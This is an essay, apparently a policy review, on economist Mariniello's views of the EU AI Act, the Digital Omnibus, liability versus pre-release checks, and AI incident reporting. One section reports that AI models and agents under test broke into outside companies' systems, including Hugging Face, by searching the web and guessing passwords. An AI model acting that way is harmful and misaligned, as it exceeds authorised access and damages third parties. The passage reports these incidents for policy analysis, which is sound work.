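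One of his examples is a study of e-commerce in which removing gender bias from AI prediction models raised financial costs by 8 to 10 per cent. Mariniello regards this as a cost of fairness that simpler paperwork cannot remove. Likewise, when Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, complained that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 per cent compared with American ones, Mariniello replied that the law makes data more expensive by design. He also looked at the impact assessments for 14 major digital proposals since 2019 and found that none mentioned a possible negative effect on growth.

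The brief is consistent with the March article only if the burden of protection is small compared with the gap. That is plausible, but Mariniello gives no overall estimate in either text. In March he also relies on an argument he had treated more sceptically in November, that weaker protection may undermine trust and so reduce demand for digital services. He immediately qualifies it by saying that demand for AI will probably grow whatever regulators do.

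He does concede in March that rules can burden small companies disproportionately and favour market concentration. According to the November brief, complying with the GDPR costs small and medium-sized firms up to €500,000 a year and large organisations up to €10 million. Much of this cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, and markets for web technology have become more concentrated since the law took effect. He also concedes in March that legislators may fail to anticipate new risks, such as those from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. That is a reason to revise the rules, though not necessarily to loosen them.

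### What the Omnibus changed

Mariniello opposed the reform before the Commission published it. In a Bruegel article on 13 November 2025, he argued that competitiveness is relative, and that large American companies might gain most from easier access to Europeans' data. European firms could then improve and still fall further behind. He welcomed some of the expected changes, including a single place to report cybersecurity incidents and simpler documentation for smaller companies.

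In March he listed three ways the plan would weaken users' rights. AI companies could more easily train on sensitive data, employers and others could leave more decisions entirely to machines, and developers who judged their own systems not to be high-risk would no longer have to register them in a public database. He treated two Commission proposals as one plan. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus*, one amends the AI Act and the other amends the GDPR and other data laws.

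Only the AI Act proposal became law in July 2026. The law's full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), names the AI Act and the EU's aviation and machinery regulations but not the GDPR, so Mariniello's objection about automated decisions does not apply to it. Legislators partly met his concern about registration. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that developers must still register these systems, though with less information, and that authorities can ask to see the assessment.

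Besides postponing the high-risk rules, the amendment takes AI in machinery out of their direct scope and lets the Commission set requirements under machinery law instead. It also gives small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, more help with compliance. Wójtowicz (2026), in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, adds that all developers may now use sensitive data to detect bias in their systems, which only makers of high-risk systems could do before. This does not give them general permission to train on such data.

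People who disagree about regulation are unhappy with the Omnibus for different reasons. Wójtowicz thinks the delay mostly helps American providers and deprives European companies of the predictable rules they had prepared for. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, believes the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo's criticism makes it harder to learn from the Omnibus whether deregulation works, because if European AI companies do no better in the next few years, supporters of looser rules can reply that legislators postponed the burden without removing it.

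### The case that the rules do hold companies back

The Act began to affect companies before most of its high-risk rules applied. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, report on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, business associations and civil society groups in September and October 2025. Some companies avoided high-risk systems even when this meant losing business. Others described longer development times and sceptical investors, and several said that customers hesitated to use AI for fear of breaking the law.

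The interviews also show where the costs arise. The online bank N26 said that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90 per cent with checks it already carries out under German banking rules. A legal technology firm could not tell whether adapting a model for each country would legally make it a new model. The head of research at Empion, a recruitment technology company, complained that firms that take the law seriously spend heavily on compliance while competitors ignore it, since no authority was yet enforcing it. These costs add very little protection for users, so much of this burden would count as inefficiency under Mariniello's own framework.

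Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the law, but the standards came late, which made the uncertainty worse. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they had published only one by then, on quality management. On 13 November 2025 Mariniello wrote that companies consider uncertainty a bigger barrier to investment than regulation, but uncertainty about what the law requires comes from regulation itself.

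The interviews are limited as evidence because the researchers chose participants for their variety, not to represent all European firms, and because the German AI Association supported the study. Most participants backed the Act's aims. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones. Empion's head of research called the Act a potential major obstacle to innovation, but also said that its requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that customers were still signing contracts.

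Survey results point the same way but are also mixed. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes an October 2025 survey in which a third of developers at small European technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 per cent had not. These are developers' own accounts, and users may be better off without a feature that was removed after a safety check.

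Delayed launches are easier to observe, but it is still hard to tell what caused them. Meyers (2025) writes in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that technology firms appear to have slowed or paused some AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. A paper on the website of the German internet industry association eco gives the example of Spotify, a Swedish company that launched its AI DJ in North America in February 2023 but was slow to bring it to the EU. However, the AI Act was still a draft then, and the paper attributes the delay to wider barriers to trade between member states.

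The largest estimate of the economic cost comes from the IMF. In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) expect AI to raise European productivity by a total of about 1 per cent over five years, and calculate that regulation could reduce this gain by more than 30 per cent, or roughly 0.3 percentage points. The result depends on the assumption that regulation halves exposure to AI in the tasks, occupations and sectors it affects. It also combines AI safety rules with privacy law and occupational requirements, so it does not isolate the effect of the AI Act.

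Investors' reaction to the Commission's original proposal in April 2021 complicates the case against regulation. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, a study published by the IMF, found that shares in firms that combined a larger presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns around that time, and that the effect was stronger for high-risk AI. The study attributes this to the value of experience with EU regulation. This is some evidence that the Act could help established European companies against foreign rivals, but the same advantage would make it harder for start-ups to compete with them.

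### Makers of models and firms that use them

Most of this evidence concerns firms that build or use AI systems for particular purposes, not companies such as Mistral that make general-purpose models. The duties on makers of such models apply equally to American companies that sell them in the EU, so the rules put a European maker at a disadvantage mainly if it is smaller or earns more of its revenue in Europe. Large differences in capital are a more convincing explanation for European makers' weaker position.

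The effect on users matters more for the strategy Mariniello recommends. In Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), he argues that Europe can gain more by adopting AI than by competing to build the most advanced models. Any lead is temporary, he writes, because rivals catch up quickly. European firms could instead adapt smaller models to their own data and industries. He thinks where a model comes from matters less than the rules its maker follows. Calcara (2026) similarly sees Europe's advantage in trusted applications for particular sectors, built on strong regulation and good data.

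This strategy makes the complaints from N26 and from hesitant customers harder to dismiss. If Europe's gains are to come from adopting AI, a rule that discourages a hospital or a small manufacturer from using it does more damage than one that slows a model maker. Only 13.48 per cent of European firms reported using AI, according to the January 2025 Eurostat figures that Meyers cites. Mariniello's claim that regulation plays a marginal role is therefore weakest for the firms his strategy depends on.

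Relying on foreign models also carries the risk of losing access to them. The summary of an article Bruegel published on 19 October 2026 suggests that China's limits on foreign use of its models could show Europe that it must do more to develop its own. In February, Mariniello had partly allowed for this risk by supporting open-source AI and enough computing capacity to keep the economy running in a disruption. But if access to foreign models becomes unreliable, their origin matters more than he supposed.

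The most useful evidence on model makers would compare the funding and release dates of European companies with those of similar companies in countries such as Canada or the United Kingdom. If the European companies fell behind only after the model duties took effect in August 2025, Mariniello's position would be harder to defend. It would also help to know how much of their budgets they spend on compliance. If they kept pace and spent little on compliance, critics would have to explain any remaining gap by something other than these duties.

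The postponement will allow a better test of how the rules affect firms that use AI. Standalone systems, such as those for hiring, will come under the high-risk rules eight months before AI built into regulated products. Researchers can compare how quickly firms adopt each kind during that period, and compare both with adoption of the same tools outside the EU. They would need figures from well before 2027, since some companies have already changed their plans in anticipation of the rules. A fall in the use of hiring tools would show that the rules hold back adoption. Whether that was justified would depend on how many of the abandoned tools treated applicants unfairly.

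## Checks before release or liability after harm

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's checks but did not strengthen the law that applies once an AI system has caused harm. According to Bruegel's summary, Mariniello's policy brief of 11 June, *The right balance*, had called for a lighter burden before release in exchange for robust monitoring, judicial review and liability afterwards, to curb harm "without stifling markets".

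The summary does not specify which duties he would cut, who would do the monitoring or what liability rule would apply, and it does not mention makers of general-purpose models. A likely candidate for removal is the accuracy requirement for high-risk systems, which he had questioned in November 2025.

Bruegel's summary of his 16 September article has a different emphasis. It describes EU rules as focused on assessing risk before a product reaches the market, and also calls for more supervision and liability to deal with harm after deployment. It does not mention lighter duties in return. Mariniello may not have changed his mind. Between June and September, AI companies had disclosed that models under test had broken into other firms' systems, which made it a bad time to ask for fewer checks.

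### When liability makes companies careful

The main advantage of liability is that it leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows its product better than a regulator does. In a hypothetical example that is not Mariniello's, a company can spend €3 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of causing €1 billion in harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Expected harm falls from €10 million to €5 million, a reduction larger than the precaution's cost. A company that would have to pay for all the harm will therefore take the precaution without a regulator's instruction.

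Now suppose that a regulator requires the precaution from 100 companies, but only 20 make a product that carries this risk. All 100 together would spend €300 million to prevent €100 million in expected harm. Under liability, only the 20 would spend anything, and they would prevent the same harm for €60 million. This is the best economic argument for Mariniello's exchange, and it applies to any rule that covers many harmless products to catch a few dangerous ones.

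The argument assumes that the company can pay and that its victims can win in court. If either assumption fails, the company may skip a precaution that society would want it to take:

| Most the company can pay | Chance that victims win | Expected damages saved | Takes the €3 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion or more | 100% | €5 million | Yes |
| €400 million | 100% | €2 million | No |
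| €1 billion or more | 50% | €2.5 million | No |
| €800 million | 70% | €2.8 million | No |

A company that can pay only €400 million faces expected damages of €4 million without the precaution and €2 million with it, so it saves less than the precaution costs. Even if victims always win, the precaution makes financial sense only for a company that can pay at least €600 million. Economists call companies below that level "judgment-proof". In AI they are mostly smaller firms, for which Mariniello concedes that regulation can be disproportionately heavy. Liability therefore deters these firms least, although they would gain the most from lighter checks.

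He could reply that insurance should be compulsory. An insurer that covers the full €1 billion would charge a company without the precaution about €5 million more, which restores the incentive to take it. But the insurer would have to inspect the company before setting the premium, so a private firm would do some of the checking that the state had given up. The insurer would also need data on how often AI systems cause harm, and little exists so far.

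Monitoring is a better reply, because a regulator can fine a company before anyone gets hurt. The Act's maximum fine for a small model maker is €15 million. If the regulator discovered a missing precaution one time in four and imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be €3.75 million, enough to make the precaution worthwhile even for a company with few assets. Monitoring can replace an approval procedure, but the regulator can fine a company only for omitting a precaution that some rule required.

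### Harm that money cannot repair

Damages cannot undo deaths or the release of a pathogen made with a model's help, and compensation for the largest harms would exceed any company's assets. Mariniello has cited irreversible harm as a reason for the EU's ex-ante rules. In a 2024 interview with the business school IESE, Gabriele Mazzini, a chief architect of the AI Act, contrasted the American approach of remedying harm after it occurs with the European approach of preventing it.

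Mariniello could lighten the burden selectively, keeping the safety duties for the most capable models, where irreversible harm is most plausible, and cutting duties for systems whose mistakes a court can put right. He could also rely on monitoring to catch early signs of trouble, since the Commission can restrict or recall a model. That works for a model that runs on its maker's own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so open models need checks before release.

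The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports liability for AI companies but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. He thinks liability is pointless without suitable regulation. Mariniello's proposal seems less open to this criticism because it combines monitoring with liability and would reduce but, according to Bruegel's summary, not abolish the duties that apply before release. But the criticism would apply to legislators who adopted only the lighter duties and postponed the monitoring and liability.

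### Proving who caused the harm

A rejected job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool was biased has to show that it was and that the bias led to the rejection. The applicant must also work out whether to blame the employer, the firm that built the tool or the maker of the underlying model. The evidence is usually on the companies' computers.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused what its AI system did. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, examined the directive as a way to give makers of generative AI a financial reason to invest in safety. The Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025.

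Critics of that decision argued that it would hurt European companies as well as victims. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) said that firms building on other companies' models would face fragmented and unpredictable law, while the largest technology companies had the legal resources to cope. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* also describes hard-to-navigate national standards for fault, causation and damages. If the critics are right, a common liability law could reduce the burden on smaller firms, and Mariniello would not have to present stronger liability only as something firms accept in exchange for lighter checks.

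A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. National law still governs most claims outside the directive.

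The maker of a general-purpose model can be liable under these rules, because the directive also covers manufacturers of defective components. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, or the loss of private data. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so the rejected applicant still has to rely on national law. CEPA observes that cases of discrimination, reputational harm and automated decisions tend to be low in value and hard to prove, and that a liability framework would make them cheaper to bring. The directive therefore helps least with the everyday harms that damages could adequately remedy.

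A company can also defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This could matter a great deal for AI, because even a model's maker often cannot predict its behaviour.

The records the AI Act requires can make claims easier to prove. DLA Piper's *Diritto Intelligente Issue n. 19* describes draft Italian decrees under which a company's compliance file, including logs, technical documentation and evidence of human oversight, would become decisive in civil cases. If the company failed to produce it, the court could accept the claimant's version of the facts. The Product Liability Directive similarly lets a court presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements. Cutting ex-ante duties could therefore weaken the liability Mariniello wants in exchange.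 To avoid this, he would have to cut selectively, for example removing approvals that duplicate other checks while keeping logs and test results.

Parliament is divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the centrist groups that support the Commission president disagreed about this in October. A Green member compared AI with an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, argued in an interview with Jahangir for a new European approach because it is hard to assign responsibility along the chain from model maker to user. Opponents can reasonably reply that the new product liability rules have not yet produced a judgment. But if they win, the EU will have eased the checks without providing most of the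 liability that Mariniello proposed in return.

### Harm during testing

Incidents in 2026 showed a problem that neither checks before release nor liability after harm clearly covers. In September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had broken into three outside companies during a cybersecurity test, by searching the web and guessing passwords. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. In OpenAI's case, AI agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

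A requirement to test models before release would not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during tests. Makers of systemic-risk models have a duty to do adversarial testing. The useful precautions would have been rules on how companies test, such as a requirement to keep the model off the open internet.

According to Bruegel's summary, Mariniello's September article concerns harm after deployment, so it does not directly address these cases. The Product Liability Directive would not help much either, because it covers products that have reached the market or been put into service, and only individuals can claim under it. The companies whose systems the models entered would have to sue under national law. Proving the cause would at least be easier for them than for the job applicant, because one company made the model, designed the test and kept the logs. Mariniello could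 reasonably extend his proposal to harm during testing, since a duty to pay for damage can apply whether or not the product is on sale.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a test that escapes into the real world by accident. The Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, but Article 55 requires makers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that arise from development as well as use. The Commission says it already has the tools it needs, but legal experts told Soares they were unsure how far those tools extend.

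### How EU incident reporting performed

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, whereas California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The European system did fairly well by that comparison, but it does not require an independent investigation. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the firms that the companies' agents had breached. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.

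Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days. If a model enters another company's system and leaves without doing damage, the incident may meet neither description, although regulators would learn much from it.

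The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems sets similar limits. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, companies would have to report violations of fundamental rights only if they are serious and affect many people. One unfair rejection by a hiring tool would not count, and a company that looked at complaints one by one might never notice that there were enough to report. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that each incident involves one system and has one cause. When several agents interact, small errors can add up to serious harm even though no single agent has failed badly enough to trigger a report.

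Regulators had become more active by November. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. But Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents, and that governments are demanding change.

This is a problem for any system that relies on monitoring after release, including Mariniello's, because a regulator cannot monitor companies well if it knows only what they choose to tell it. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would also have loosened monitoring by dropping the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan for products already on the market, according to the copy published by the Council of the EU. This conflicts with the exchange Mariniello proposed seven months later, which depends on better information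 after release.

### A common floor for reporting

Mariniello addressed this problem in an article of 9 November, urging Europe to lead on a global compact for reporting AI incidents. According to Bruegel's summary, a "common floor" for sharing information about AI failures would improve safety and could help offset major risks. The term suggests a minimum that every participating country would accept and any could exceed. The EU could then keep its own reporting duties while learning about failures elsewhere.

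Other governments were already discussing the idea. Twelve days earlier, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had proposed a voluntary cross-border pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses, starting with shared categories and a secure way to send reports. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, but nobody set a timetable. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* already provides a common format, with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. Governments therefore need an agreement that companies must report incidents more than they need a new format.

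Incident reporting would support the rest of Mariniello's programme, because insurers need data to set premiums and courts need evidence of what a careful company could have foreseen. But stronger liability discourages companies from reporting incidents, since a frank report could help a claimant win. Legislators could reduce this conflict by barring claimants from using the report itself while still letting them obtain the underlying logs. They could also make the penalty for hiding an incident larger than the likely damages.

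Some governments also want more checks before release. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Mandatory testing is compatible with Mariniello's exchange if he would lighten duties only for less capable systems, but hard to reconcile with it if he would also lighten them for frontier models.

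### Who would do the monitoring

Monitoring after release gives the regulator more discretion than checking documents does, because the regulator has to decide which signs of harm to investigate. This discretion makes political pressure more of a concern. In his March 2026 brief for Bruegel, Mariniello cites a study of American banks which found that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them. He also cites research which found that independence improved competition authorities' enforcement, but not when governments kept some control in practice.

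He acknowledges that there is no evidence yet that the Commission has enforced its digital laws incorrectly, and that inaction is hard to detect. Judicial review, another part of the June proposal, would correct only some of the errors. The EU's Court of Justice can annul a decision against a company or change the fine, but when the Commission never opens a case, the company's victims have no decision to contest.

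Mariniello proposes an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act, partly because AI law is still changing. The June proposal would change it further. It would also make an agency legally harder to create, because EU case law lets the Commission delegate discretion only within objective limits that courts can review. An agency could stay within those limits more easily when checking a file against a list of requirements than when judging whether a company reacted properly to an unexpected harm. Mariniello expects an agency for the Digital Services Act to take three to four years to set up. If an AI agency took as long and legislators approved it straight after the Act's 2029 review, it would start work in 2032 or 2033.

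National courts are already independent of the Commission, so liability could provide some of the protection from political pressure that Mariniello wants from an agency, and provide it sooner. His example is Ofcom, the British media regulator, whose investigation of the social network X led to American threats against the United Kingdom in January 2026. He considers such threats empty because the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations. The same reasoning applies to a judge hearing an injured person's claim against an American model maker. But courts can act only when someone has suffered a loss and can afford to sue, so near misses would remain the AI Office's responsibility.
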